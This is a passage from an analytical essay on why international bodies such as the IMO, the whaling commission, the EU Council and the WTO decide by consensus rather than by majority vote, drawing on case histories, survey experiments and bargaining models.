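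Germany joined the convention in 1994, France and Japan in 1996 and the United Kingdom in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but its Senate has never approved the convention. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond any country's control.

This case supports the model's main claim. The minority refused to take part, the decision was worth little without their participation, and the majority gave way. It also supports the authors' guess that members with less to lose will end up with a veto. But the majority had other reasons to give way besides fear of defection. Metal prices had fallen and commercial mining looked decades away, so the developing countries were giving up revenue that few of them still expected. After the Cold War, many had also become less attached to state-run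 industry.

The majority conceded only the part of the treaty that depended on the minority. The rules on coastal waters, fishing zones and navigation remained, and the United States follows most of them as customary law. Outvoting a powerful state can therefore be worthwhile if most of the agreement works without that state.

### Whaling: outvoting states that can opt out

Members of the International Whaling Commission outvoted the whaling states even though they knew those states could legally refuse to comply. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a three-quarters majority of those voting can change catch limits, but any government that objects within 90 days is exempt.

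On 23 July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal received 25 votes, one more than the 24 it needed, with seven against and five abstentions. Of the seven countries that voted against it, Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections, although Peru soon withdrew its own. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea accepted the decision at first.

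The later history of the main whaling states varied:

| State | Response to the moratorium |
|---|---|
| Norway | Kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993 |
| Iceland | Did not object, left in 1992, and returned in 2002 with a reservation that exempts it |
| Japan | Withdrew its objection, stopped commercial whaling by 1988, continued whaling under research permits, and left in 2019 |

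Japan gave up its objection because the United States threatened to cut Japanese access to fishing grounds in American waters. Under the simplified condition, Japan now had more to lose by defying the moratorium than by complying. The model leaves out such pressure because, in it, a defector loses only the benefits of cooperation. The ozone treaty's bans on trade with states that reject its controls also make it harder to stay outside.

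Japan continued to catch whales for what it called scientific research, which the convention allows. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for this exception. In September 2018 Japan asked the commission to allow some commercial whaling again and to make it easier to change the rules. Members rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. Three months later Japan announced that it would leave. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting in Japanese waters the next day.

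Japan's exit shows that repeated defeats can drive a member out, but it came almost 37 years after the moratorium vote. In the model, a state complies partly because it expects to win later votes. Japan had little reason to expect that after 2018, so staying was probably worth almost nothing to it. A single defeat is much less dangerous in a body whose alliances change from issue to issue.

The whaling case does not fit well with the theory that fear of defection prevents votes. The majority knew that the losers might opt out, and it voted anyway. Because of the opt-out, neither side lost much. Japan and Norway could stay in the commission without giving up whaling immediately, while the majority protected whales from every country that did stop. Unlike the proposals in the basic model, the moratorium did not need full participation to be useful. Even Japan's exit did not undo it, since Japan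 ended its Antarctic hunt when it left.

Other outvoted states have complied without an opt-out. Governments in the EU routinely do, although some refused to carry out its 2015 decision to relocate refugees. But this record probably makes voting look safer than it is. If majorities call votes mainly when they expect the losers to comply, the record leaves out most cases in which the losers would have defected. Evidence about those cases has to come from proposals that a majority supported but did not put to a vote. The recent talks on emissions from shipping look like such a case, although the majority may not have been large enough to win a vote.

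### How the IMO adopts rules for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for shipping. Its pollution rules are in a treaty called MARPOL, which its Marine Environment Protection Committee regularly amends. Adopting an amendment takes two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting, according to *Article 16 Amendments* on acts.co.za.

The amendment then normally takes effect by tacit acceptance, which means the parties are deemed to have accepted it unless enough of them object by a deadline the committee sets. In October 2016, for example, the committee adopted an IMO resolution with new rules on reporting ships' fuel use. The rules would fail only if at least a third of the parties, or parties whose merchant fleets made up at least half of the world's tonnage, objected before 1 September 2017. Otherwise they would enter into force on 1 March 2018.

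BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipping association, gives 16 months as the minimum time from adoption to entry into force. The IMO has used tacit acceptance for about 50 years to amend MARPOL and its main treaty on safety at sea. Shipowners like tacit acceptance because they know in advance when a rule will take effect.

MARPOL also allows explicit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, have accepted it. A government that does nothing delays an amendment under this procedure but helps it under tacit acceptance. Switching between the two procedures can therefore matter as much as changing the majority needed for adoption.

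A party can also declare that it does not accept an amendment, but this opt-out is less useful than the one in whaling because other parties can still apply the rule to foreign ships that enter their ports. A shipping company therefore gains little by registering its ships in a state that has opted out if those ships trade with states that have not.

### The vote of April 2025 and the American campaign

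In 2023 the IMO's members agreed to aim for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping by about 2050. The Net-Zero Framework, the plan to achieve this, would have limited the emissions from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel and tightened the limit over time. Ships above the limit would have had to buy "remedial units", and the money would have gone into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. UN News (2025) described the framework as the first legally binding global system for cutting emissions from ships, which produce almost 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases.

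In April 2025, after closed late-night negotiations, the committee approved the draft, but only for circulation, with formal adoption due in October. India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* reports that 63 countries voted yes, including the EU's 27 members, China, India, Brazil and Japan, while 16 oil-producing states voted no. The supporters had 80 per cent of the votes cast, well above two-thirds. BIMCO points out that many states abstained and that the United States did not attend, so support was weaker than the margin suggests.

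Over the summer the United States campaigned against the plan. It threatened countries that supported a global fee with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

Such threats differ from defection in the model. The United States indicated that it would ignore the rule if it lost the vote, but it also threatened to punish other governments for supporting the rule, which made voting yes riskier whether or not the rule passed. Threats of punishment can break up a majority before a vote, whereas fear of defection only makes a majority reluctant to use the votes it has.

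### October 2025: a majority votes to postpone

The committee held an extraordinary session in London in October 2025 to adopt the framework. Objections were stronger than before. Some delegations said MARPOL was unsuitable for a system that collected money, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could use it for this if they chose. Opponents also proposed explicit acceptance. The framework's fixed dates assumed the 16-month procedure, so BIMCO thought some requirements might have applied retroactively if acceptance took longer.

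The committee came close to voting on which procedure to use, but first Singapore moved to postpone the session and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on the motion, according to the lawyers Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, and the session was adjourned for a year. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that 21 states abstained, including Greece and Cyprus, two major shipowning countries that broke with most of the EU.

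The opponents thus used a majority vote to delay a decision. Postponement needed only a simple majority, or 54 of the 106 votes cast, while adoption would have needed two-thirds.

The framework's supporters may not have had a two-thirds majority. If the same 106 states had voted on the framework itself, it would have needed 71 votes, 22 more than the 49 cast against postponement. Even with the support of all 21 abstainers, it would have had only 70 of 127 votes, or 55 per cent. It could have passed only if a good number of the states that voted for delay had supported it or abstained. These figures are rough, because only parties to the treaty can vote on an amendment and some states may have wanted both the framework and more time.

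Reports at the time differed on how much support the Net-Zero Framework had. India Shipping News wrote that a clear majority favoured adoption, and it blamed "procedural sabotage" by the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers. The Maritime Executive wrote in *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* that there was a strong possibility the framework would have lost. It suggested that some supporters might see the adjournment as a victory, because they could now change the text and try again. Both reports could be right, since a clear majority can still fall short of the two-thirds needed for adoption.

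The majority's weakness may therefore explain the result even if no state feared defection. But the two explanations are hard to separate here, because the American threats may be one reason the majority was weak. Support for the framework fell from 63 votes in April to perhaps 49 in October. Some states may have changed their minds about its cost and others may have feared sanctions, but we cannot tell which from the public vote.

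### December 2026: no vote at all

The committee returned to the subject in spring 2026. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez told the members "we have to rebuild trust". The members planned to resume the extraordinary session on 4 December 2026, if the committee's ordinary meeting that week confirmed it.

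A working group met in late November but did not agree on a text. Several delegations now argued that MARPOL's rules on air pollution could not include compulsory payments. On 30 November, the first morning of the committee's meeting, the IMO extended the meeting to include 4 December, the day it had reserved for the extraordinary session. As Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) explains, formal adoption could take place only in that session, so the extension ruled out a vote. In his opening speech, Dominguez asked for a measure that was "effective, feasible and agreed by all", although MARPOL requires only a two-thirds majority.

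According to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, Dominguez said after the meeting that members had not voted on the framework because they wanted a deal that would unite them. Forcing a vote that left members divided might have made it harder to write the guidelines, put the rules into practice, and set up verification and certification systems. The more the parties come together, he said, "the more progress we actually make in the long term".

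This is close to the argument that a vote achieves only what the losers will carry out. The framework would depend on governments to inspect ships, check fuel certificates and collect data for years after its adoption. A hostile minority could obstruct each of these steps without leaving the IMO. Countries that register many ships would be especially important, and The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that large flag states had joined the opposition. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register roughly two-fifths of the world's tonnage. If they and a few other large registries objected after a vote, they could reach half of the tonnage, which would stop tacit acceptance.

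But Dominguez's explanation is weak evidence of what the member states were thinking. The head of an organisation has good reason to describe a lack of votes as a search for unity, and he had been confident that the framework would pass in 2025. His explanation would be more persuasive if supporters had clearly had a two-thirds majority and still chosen not to vote.

It remains uncertain whether they had that many. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most parties backed the framework, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states. In *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, similarly blames "a handful of countries" for the lack of progress. Neither source gives a count, and Carbon Brief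 adds that even the weaker compromise text might not win the majority it needs.

American pressure also continued. The Maritime Executive, citing the Financial Times, reports that US Federal Maritime Commission chair Laura DiBella threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan. The United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that liquefied natural gas would be among the scheme's eligible alternative fuels.

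### What the search for agreement cost

The members left London with a three-page outline. It would replace the framework's two sets of emissions targets with a single set that splits into two at a date still to be agreed. It would also let shipping companies meet their obligations by investing in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund, an idea that came from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and other countries. A delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work". If shipowners choose the investments and keep the returns, they will probably favour profitable projects over helping poor island states.

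Dominguez said the April 2027 talks would concentrate on the new text. Just before the meeting ended, Schuler (2026) noted in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that the original framework was still technically available but looked increasingly unlikely to be adopted unchanged. If the extraordinary session resumes in October 2027, as members have discussed, the 16-month minimum means any new rules could not enter into force before February 2029. Ships would first have to comply in 2030, two years later than under the original plan.

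The delay has led some supporters to consider acting without the whole membership. The campaign group Transport & Environment called for a "coalition of the willing" in *'Groundhog day' climate talks leave shipping industry adrift* and pointed out that the EU already regulates shipping emissions. Maggi and Morelli reach a similar result when they drop the assumption that a proposal works only if everyone takes part. If members care too little about the future to accept being outvoted, the best option is for supporters to go ahead alone, provided there are enough of them to make it worthwhile.

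That version of the model assumes that only the participants benefit, but countries outside the coalition would also benefit from a cooler climate, without paying. Even governments that want lower emissions would therefore be tempted to stay out. Shipping companies also dislike the idea, because they could face a different charge in each region. Their main association, the International Chamber of Shipping, wants the IMO's rules, once in force, to replace regional charges. Simon Kofe, Tuvalu's transport minister, suggested another way around the deadlock, telling reporters that his country might take "the fight elsewhere", including to the International Court of Justice.

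## Does outvoting a state make a decision less legitimate?

Fear of defection is a practical reason not to outvote a state. Governments that defend consensus often also argue that a majority decision lacks legitimacy, meaning that the body had no right to impose it. This objection combines a moral claim and a factual one. The moral claim is that states are sovereign equals, so a group of them wrongs another state by binding it against its will. The factual claim is that people and governments will regard a majority decision as less legitimate and so support it less. Surveys and interviews can test only the factual claim, because the moral claim could be true even if voters never noticed how states had decided.

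### Sovereign equality and consent

The moral claim rests on a traditional principle of international law, that a rule binds a state only if the state has agreed to it. In *Against Consent*, the law professor Andrew Guzman (2012) accepts that this principle does some good, because states can refuse rules that would harm them and so harmful rules tend to fail. But rules that would help most states and harm a few tend to fail too, and Guzman argues that lawyers and governments almost entirely ignore this drawback.

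There is also a simple reply to the moral claim, which is that a state consents to later votes when it joins a treaty that allows them. A state that joins the Montreal Protocol, for example, accepts the article that lets two-thirds of the parties tighten the limits. The reply is weaker when the power is broad, or when a government ratified the treaty decades ago and leaving would now be very damaging. Consent to a particular rule can be reluctant too. Guzman's example is the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which most developing countries did not want but accepted because they could not otherwise join the WTO.

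Guzman also finds the legitimacy objection somewhat circular. Majority decisions seem illegitimate partly because states are so reluctant to give up the requirement of consent. Their reluctance therefore cannot also prove that the requirement is right.

Even states that accept voting disagree about how many votes each should have. At the San Francisco conference that founded the UN in 1945, the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo defended the great powers' veto by arguing that equal votes would give each citizen of Iceland as much voting power as 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese. Lockwood Payton, who quotes him, replies that if population were the test, India, Indonesia and Brazil should have had more votes than the United Kingdom or France.

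Weighting votes by wealth is open to a different objection, because it gives the most votes to states that are already powerful. At the IMF, a minority of countries can outvote the rest. Some bodies compromise by using two counts, as the EU Council does when it counts both the states in favour and the share of the population they represent.

Consensus lets members avoid arguing about how much each state's vote should count. Small states have the same right to object as large ones, and large states keep the influence that their money and markets give them. This is an advantage in a body whose members could never agree on a formula for weighting votes, but they face the same argument again as soon as somebody calls a vote.

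### Does the public mind majority voting?

The most direct experiment appears in Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi's 2017 working paper, *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, which became a journal article in 2019. In February 2016, the researchers surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. Respondents read about a "Global Climate Conference" of about 190 countries that negotiates how much each must cut its emissions. The researchers randomly varied whether the conference decided by consensus or by majority, and whether its decisions took effect automatically or only after the national legislature approved them. They then asked whether the conference served an important role in society and whether it should go on making decisions.

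The researchers compared majority voting with automatic effect against consensus with legislative approval. On average, neither change made a significant difference in either country. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in agreement that the conference was important ran from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 13 in the United States, and from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 3 in Germany. These results make a collapse in public support unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate loss in Germany.

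The German result is also hard to interpret because Germans did not think majority voting gave their country significantly less control than consensus. Americans thought it did, but they still did not regard the conference as less legitimate. However, the researchers told people only what the voting rule was. Hearing that other countries had outvoted their own might have provoked a stronger reaction.

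The one exception to the null result was that Americans who were extremely interested in international politics were more likely to want the conference to continue if it had majority voting and automatic effect. But they were not significantly more likely to call it important, and Anderson and colleagues tested several subgroups, so this exception may be due to chance.

People in the EU seem to prefer majority voting to unanimity. For *Institutional reform and public attitudes toward EU decision making*, Hahm, Hilpert and König (2019) surveyed about 13,000 people in 13 member states between December 2017 and March 2018, asking them to choose between pairs of imaginary designs for the EU. The designs differed in who proposed laws, who adopted them, who punished states that broke them, and whether governments voted by majority or had to be unanimous. Respondents in all 13 countries preferred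 majority voting, including in small countries such as Denmark and Ireland, and so did people with a strong attachment to their own nation. But the EU already decides most laws by majority, so respondents may partly have been choosing what they knew.

Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, found that international authority can reduce people's confidence in an organisation. In May 2019 they showed about 2,000 people in Germany and 2,000 in the United States descriptions of imaginary organisations and asked how much confidence they had in each, on a scale from 1 to 9. The table gives the average effect of changing one part of the description.

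| Change in the description | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| "Extensive" rather than "limited" power over member countries | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Solves most important problems rather than few | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| Benefits all countries equally rather than some more than others | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| Information about decisions is public rather than confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Citizens have a say rather than only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |

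The description "extensive power" reduced confidence by about a fifth of a point, while "some power" had no effect. Dellmuth and Tallberg did not mention voting rules, so their experiment did not repeat the earlier one. The two results are compatible if people care little about a voting rule as such but dislike powerful organisations. In that case, how much outvoting a state damages legitimacy may depend on what its government tells its people afterwards. Anderson and colleagues similarly warn that politicians or the media could provoke a backlash by presenting such a change as a loss of control.

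### Does unanimity win more support for a policy?

*The responsive public* (Mikulaschek, 2021) tests whether division among governments reduces support for their decisions. It reports surveys of 2,556 people in Austria and 2,542 in Germany in August and September 2020. Respondents read about two proposals, one for €500 billion in pandemic aid and one for moving 40,000 refugees to other EU countries. Some read that the EU Council had accepted a proposal unanimously. Others read that it had accepted the proposal although four or five small members voted against it, or that it had rejected the proposal because either a few countries or most members opposed it.

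On average, acceptance by the Council raised support for a policy by 3 to 7 percentage points compared with rejection. The effect was 5 to 12 points among people who trusted the Council's judgement a lot, and there was no effect among those who didn't trust it at all. Unanimity increased support for pandemic aid more than a divided vote did. For refugee policy, the difference was not statistically significant.

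The result for aid is the best experimental evidence that outvoting states reduces public support, but respondents who read about a divided vote also read that the minority objected because it opposed grants to countries in crisis. Some may have reacted to that argument rather than to the division. Another limitation is that Mikulaschek asked whether people favoured the policy, which is different from asking whether the Council had a right to adopt it.

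He suggests that governments may seek unanimity to win over the public at home. This is plausible for a pandemic fund, but it cannot explain why ministers also agree on obscure laws that newspapers ignore, because a decision cannot influence voters who have not heard of it.

### Why a losing minister may stay silent

Using interview research on the EU Council, Stéphanie Novak (2013) argues in *The Silence of Ministers* that ministers often do not register their opposition to a law because they expect voters to blame them for failing to defend the national interest. This explanation also covers less prominent laws.

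Suppose a fisheries minister in Brussels opposes a law to cut catches, but the chair has informally checked and found that enough governments support it to pass. Voting no would not stop the law, and it might hurt the minister at home, where the press could report a defeat. A minister who says nothing can instead point to some small concession and call the result a compromise.

In this example the majority has won, and consensus only hides who lost. Novak (2011) argues in *The Opacity of Consensus* that states in the Council often conceal disagreements because most of them do not want to publicise a defeat. A minister's silence is therefore no evidence that the minister considers the decision legitimate. Novak adds that avoiding blame in this way conflicts with democratic accountability, since voters cannot judge a position that their government has hidden.

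However, a recorded "no" is not always embarrassing. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2017), in *Government responsiveness in the European Union*, analysed the laws the Council had adopted since 1999. Governments were more likely to oppose laws that extended the EU's authority when their voters were sceptical of the EU, especially when parties at home were arguing about European integration. Such a government may be able to use a lost vote to show its voters that it stood up to Brussels.

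Both findings make sense if ministers vote no when voters would see it as courage and stay silent when voters would see it as failure. This behaviour may be one reason why Hungary's government, which often campaigns against Brussels, accounts for so much of the recent dissent in the Council. It also means that unanimity can decline without any change in how much governments disagree.

### A norm of accommodation

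Other scholars think the majority holds back too. The political scientist Dorothee Heisenberg argued in 2005 that consensus had become an informal institution in the EU Council. Ministers and officials who meet year after year expect to accommodate one another, even when the treaty allows a majority vote. Mareike Kleine argued in a 2013 book that governments make concessions to a colleague under unusually strong pressure at home because they may one day need the same treatment.

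In 1965 France boycotted the Council of what is now the EU, partly over plans for more majority voting. The Luxembourg compromise of January 1966 settled the dispute by committing members to seek solutions acceptable to all when one state's very important interests were at stake. France insisted that in such cases discussion must continue until everyone agreed, but the other members did not accept this. *Consensus and majority voting in the WTO* (Tijmes-Lhl, 2009) includes the compromise among the EU's ways of coping with majority rule that might hold lessons for trade.

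A minority without the votes to block a law should get little beyond the chance to save face if Novak is right, but real changes to the text if Heisenberg and Kleine are right, even though the majority could have won without making them. Both outcomes can be recorded as consensus, so researchers have to compare drafts with final laws and ask who made the changes and why. Even real concessions may reflect self-interest more than a sense of what is right. In Kleine's account, for instance, governments also worry that a colleague under pressure might not carry out the decision. Sabet, in *The Politics of Decision Making in the Council of the EU*, reviews both kinds of explanation and finds those based on self-interest more convincing.

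### The legitimacy cost of deadlock

A single veto can also seem illegitimate. Keeping an old rule is a choice too, and it binds the states that want to change it. Guzman notes that if a minority stops most states from changing a rule they are dissatisfied with, the old rule may come to seem less legitimate than the one they wanted. In the dispute over the WTO's appeal judges, for example, at most nine members have prevailed over 157. Anyone who objects to outvoting those nine should at least ask what entitles them to block the rest.

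Suppose an organisation gains extensive power over its members and, as a result, solves most important problems instead of few. If the two effects add up, a rough estimate from Dellmuth and Tallberg's figures is that confidence in the organisation would rise by about 0.2 points in Germany and less than 0.1 in the United States. So even if people dislike powerful organisations, they may have more confidence in one that solves problems. But the experiment does not show that majority voting would produce those results.

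Secrecy appears to lower confidence more. Making information about decisions public instead of confidential raised confidence by almost half a point in both countries, about twice as much as extensive power lowered it. Bodies that decide by consensus need not be secretive, but when ministers settle a law in private and adopt it without a vote, citizens may be unable to find out who wanted it, which a recorded vote would at least show.

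### How far governments believe it

The experiments tested the public and gave little support to the claim that majority voting by itself makes decisions less legitimate. It is harder to establish whether governments believe the claim, because the evidence is largely their own statements. The African and ACP groups call consensus at the WTO non-negotiable, and they may well mean it. But their members also take part in majority votes at the UN General Assembly and at CITES, so they do not seem to object to outvoting as such. They object most to being bound on matters of great economic importance, where they have most to lose.

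A better test would compare how well states carry out decisions they voted against with how well they carry out decisions they disliked but let pass. This would be difficult because, as Novak's research shows, ministers who keep quiet leave no record of what they disliked.

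## How do package deals and bargaining power produce consensus?

Members may avoid outvoting a state that objects because they fear that it will defect or that the decision will seem less legitimate. Negotiators can also get the state to drop its objection, either by offering it something it wants or by making refusal so damaging that it prefers to stay silent. In either case the members reach consensus, even if some of them dislike the result.

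### Trading one issue for another

Suppose state A exports food and state B exports medicines. One proposal would cut tariffs on food, and another would lengthen patents on medicines. The table gives invented gains and losses.

| Proposal | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower food tariffs only | +5 | −3 |
| Longer patents only | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

When two states would each block one of two proposals, neither proposal can pass alone, but both can pass together if each state gains from the combination. Political scientists call this issue linkage, and the combined text is a package deal. The 2007 agreement on HCFCs worked in a similar way, trading earlier phase-out dates for funding.

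Separate majority votes can break such a deal. Suppose a body has nine members, five with A's interests and four with B's. If they vote on each proposal separately, the five will pass the tariff cuts and defeat the patents. Each of the five then gains 5 points instead of 2, and the other four lose 3 each. Together the nine gain 13 points, compared with 18 from the package. The five could promise to support the patents later, but once they had their tariff cuts they would have little reason to keep the promise.

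Under consensus, the four can withhold their agreement until both proposals are in one text. A majority vote on the combined text would also work, but only if the five could not split it first.

### Paying for silence

If nothing on the agenda would satisfy an opponent of a proposal, its supporters may offer aid, a loan or help in another organisation. *International Vote Buying* (2013) points out that such side payments would count as bribery or election fraud within a country, but are legal and fairly routine between states. Lockwood Payton describes a market for votes in large bodies that give each state one vote. Small developing countries together have many votes to offer, and rich countries can pay for them.

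She argues that consensus suits this trade because it gives "cover" to the states that accept something in return for their agreement. In a roll call, a government that has spent months opposing a proposal has to vote for it in public. Under consensus it only has to stay silent, which is easier to explain to allies and to voters at home.

But consensus also makes it harder, in one respect, to win agreement through side payments. A state that needs only a majority can offer them to the members that ask for least and ignore the rest. Under consensus it must satisfy every member willing to object, and the last to agree can demand a lot. Side payments are therefore likely to work better on mild opponents than on determined ones.

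*Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (Eldar, 2008) examines evidence from the UN Security Council, the General Assembly, the WTO and the International Whaling Commission. It concludes that vote trading can be harmful, but that the evidence of harm is equivocal and that in several cases the practice brought important benefits. The trade between A and B leaves both better off, but it would be harder to defend if it harmed a third country.

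### The shadow of the vote

An opponent may also give way because it expects to lose a vote. Suppose nine states are negotiating a cut in emissions. The most reluctant state can tolerate a cut of up to 10 per cent, the next up to 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. A state loses nothing if the cut is within its limit, and one point for every percentage point by which the cut exceeds that limit.

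Under unanimity the largest possible cut is 10 per cent, because the most reluctant state would refuse anything higher. If six votes are enough, the six states that would accept a cut of 40 per cent or more can pass a cut of 40 per cent.

Now suppose the members try for consensus first. They all believe that if one of them refuses, there is an even chance of a vote, which would produce the 40 per cent cut, and an even chance of no cut. A vote would leave the most reluctant state 30 points worse off, so refusing would leave it 15 points worse off on average. It will accept a cut of up to 25 per cent, which would leave it no more than 15 points worse off. The other eight states can accept at least as much, so a 25 per cent cut passes by consensus.

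The states that wanted a larger cut also have a reason to agree. If they insisted on a vote, they would get a 40 per cent cut half the time and no cut the other half, an average of 20 per cent.

| Chance that a refusal leads to a vote | Largest cut the most reluctant state accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 11.5 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 17.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
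| 75 per cent | 32.5 per cent |
| Certain | 40 per cent |

The power to decide by majority increased the cut in every row except the first, even though the members never vote in any row. Someone who only counted votes could therefore miss its effect.

The IMF is probably near the bottom of this table, since Lockwood Payton cites several writers who find that its decisions differ little from what the weighted votes would produce. The WTO, whose members do not expect a vote, is near the top.

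The threat of a vote works only if losing would harm the most reluctant state. If that state could opt out after a defeat, or ignore the decision without being punished, it would again refuse anything above 10 per cent. Supporters must also have the six votes and be willing to use them.

Some trade lawyers want to make the threat of a vote more believable at the WTO. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* recommends a "visible shadow of a vote", so that members block decisions only to protect important interests, but it does not recommend hasty votes or votes won by small margins. In *A framework for WTO reform*, Pauwelyn (2026) argues that even a remote chance of a vote makes consensus "an altogether different game", and suggests starting with internal matters such as agendas and the choice of committee chairs.

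That seems too strong for decisions with high stakes. In the example, a 5 per cent chance of a vote adds only 1.5 percentage points to the cut. But a state that blocks an agenda to gain leverage elsewhere may lose little by giving way, so a small risk of defeat could change its mind. Pauwelyn's proposal to begin with such questions therefore makes sense.

### Equal votes and unequal markets

The most reluctant state in the example compares the offer with what would happen if it refused. In trade talks, it has to fear the power of the largest markets, according to *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002). Members of the GATT and the WTO are formally equal, since any of them can object. But Steinberg argues that the United States and the European Community, the EU's forerunner, dominated the drafting of proposals, and that their economic power invisibly weighted the process in their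 favor.

Steinberg distinguishes two kinds of bargaining. When states rely on the formal rules, each can block a deal that would harm it, so the results benefit everyone and are roughly balanced. When they instead use power from outside the rules, the results are lopsided and may leave some members worse off. He finds that members launched rounds of trade talks by relying on the rules and concluded them by using outside power. He calls this arrangement "organized hypocrisy". Powerful states keep the consensus rule partly because they learn from the discussions what other members want, which helps them draft a text.

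*The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009) measures bargaining power by the size of a country's market. In the GATT's early years, the American economy made up about 65 per cent of the members' combined output. By 1973 its share had fallen below 40 per cent and the European Community's had risen above 20 per cent, so each needed the other's support. The two began to consult regularly, then brought in Canada and Japan. These four, known as the Quad, often presented their decisions to the other members as already settled.

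His main evidence is the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO. In 1991 American and European negotiators agreed on a plan that they at first called "the power play":

1. The United States and the European Community would leave the original GATT of 1947.
2. They would sign a new agreement, the GATT of 1994, which was the same in substance but legally separate.
3. Leaving the old agreement would end their duty to give its members their lowest tariffs.
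4. They would offer those tariffs again only to countries that accepted all of the WTO's main agreements.

Developing countries had previously refused several of those agreements. They could still refuse, but would risk losing guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. Suppose the whole package would leave a country 3 points worse off than the old GATT. The country would block the package if refusing preserved the old GATT, but would accept it if refusing meant losing 10 points in exports. Every government can therefore consent to a deal that leaves some of them worse off than before.

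The plan is strong evidence that two members could make refusing more damaging for all the others. It does not show how much each developing country gained or lost from the final agreement, which also gave many of them better access to foreign markets.

States with large markets may have had this advantage long before 1991. *Decision & Democracy at the WTO* (2021), a review of a study by O'Hara, reports that consensus was serving as a substitute for weighted voting by the 1950s. O'Hara argues that powerful states could make more use of their market size and political influence without formal votes.

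### Why states that expect to lose want consensus

Lockwood Payton's argument that states ask for consensus when they expect to lose votes starts from an assumption about how developing and rich countries rank the possible rules:

| Preference | Developing countries | Rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| First | Votes weighted in their favour | Votes weighted in their favour |
| Second | One vote per state, simple majority | Consensus |
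| Third | Consensus | One vote per state, simple majority |
| Fourth | Votes weighted in favour of rich countries | Votes weighted in favour of developing countries |

Developing countries can rarely get their first choice, because rich countries would generally refuse to join a body whose votes were weighted against them. Of the three rules that remain, consensus is the second choice of both groups, so it is an obvious compromise. Her main example of rich countries asking for consensus is the Law of the Sea conference.

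Her data on founding charters give some support to the other half of the argument, that poor countries ask for consensus where votes are weighted against them. Among organisations that had a major power as a founder and a written consensus procedure, 64 per cent used weighted voting, compared with 43 per cent of organisations without such a procedure. But the first group contains only 14 organisations.

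She interprets the launch of the Uruguay Round the same way. A group of five developing countries and middle powers blocked consensus on starting the talks. The United States, the European Community and Japan then agreed to include subjects the group wanted instead of calling a vote, which Lockwood Payton thinks they would probably have lost. However, GATT members did vote in 1985 for a special session to launch the round, so supporters of new talks could win at least one vote on procedure, though they might still have lost one on the content of the talks.

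### Harder rules and the demand for a veto

In *The Transformation of World Trade*, Pauwelyn (2005) looks instead at how easily a state can escape a decision. He borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit", a member's ability to avoid its obligations, and "voice", its influence over decisions, including any veto. He argues that when exit becomes harder, members demand more voice.

The original GATT gave each member little voice in decisions but an easy exit from them. A simple majority of the votes cast could bind all members. Because a meeting needed only half of the members present, just over a quarter of the membership could in theory have decided for everyone. But the agreement had many exceptions and weak enforcement, and a member could leave at 60 days' notice. Pauwelyn argues that governments accepted majority voting because they could escape its results.

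The WTO reversed both conditions by making rulings nearly automatic and putting its preference for consensus in writing. Its treaty also raised several voting thresholds. Under the GATT, for example, a waiver needed two-thirds of the votes cast, but it now needs three-fourths of all members if consensus fails. Pauwelyn thinks that tougher enforcement made members want a veto over new rules, and that having this veto made them willing to accept tougher enforcement.

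GATT members were already adopting resolutions by consensus in 1955, when enforcement was still weak. Strong enforcement therefore cannot be why they first adopted the practice, although it may explain why they later defended it so firmly.

Evidence from other bodies is mixed. The parties to CITES and the members of the whaling commission can opt out of decisions and often vote, as Pauwelyn's theory predicts. But EU governments regularly outvote one another on laws that courts enforce. Pauwelyn allows for a third factor, loyalty, which can make members accept less voice. Loyalty may explain the EU's voting, but unless researchers measure it separately, they could use it to explain away any exception.

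### Who should gain from consensus at the WTO?

The three accounts make different predictions about the WTO, where each member has one vote:

| Account | Who should defend consensus | Who should gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Lockwood Payton | Rich countries, if developing countries vote together | Members that would lose a vote |
| Steinberg | The largest markets | The largest markets |
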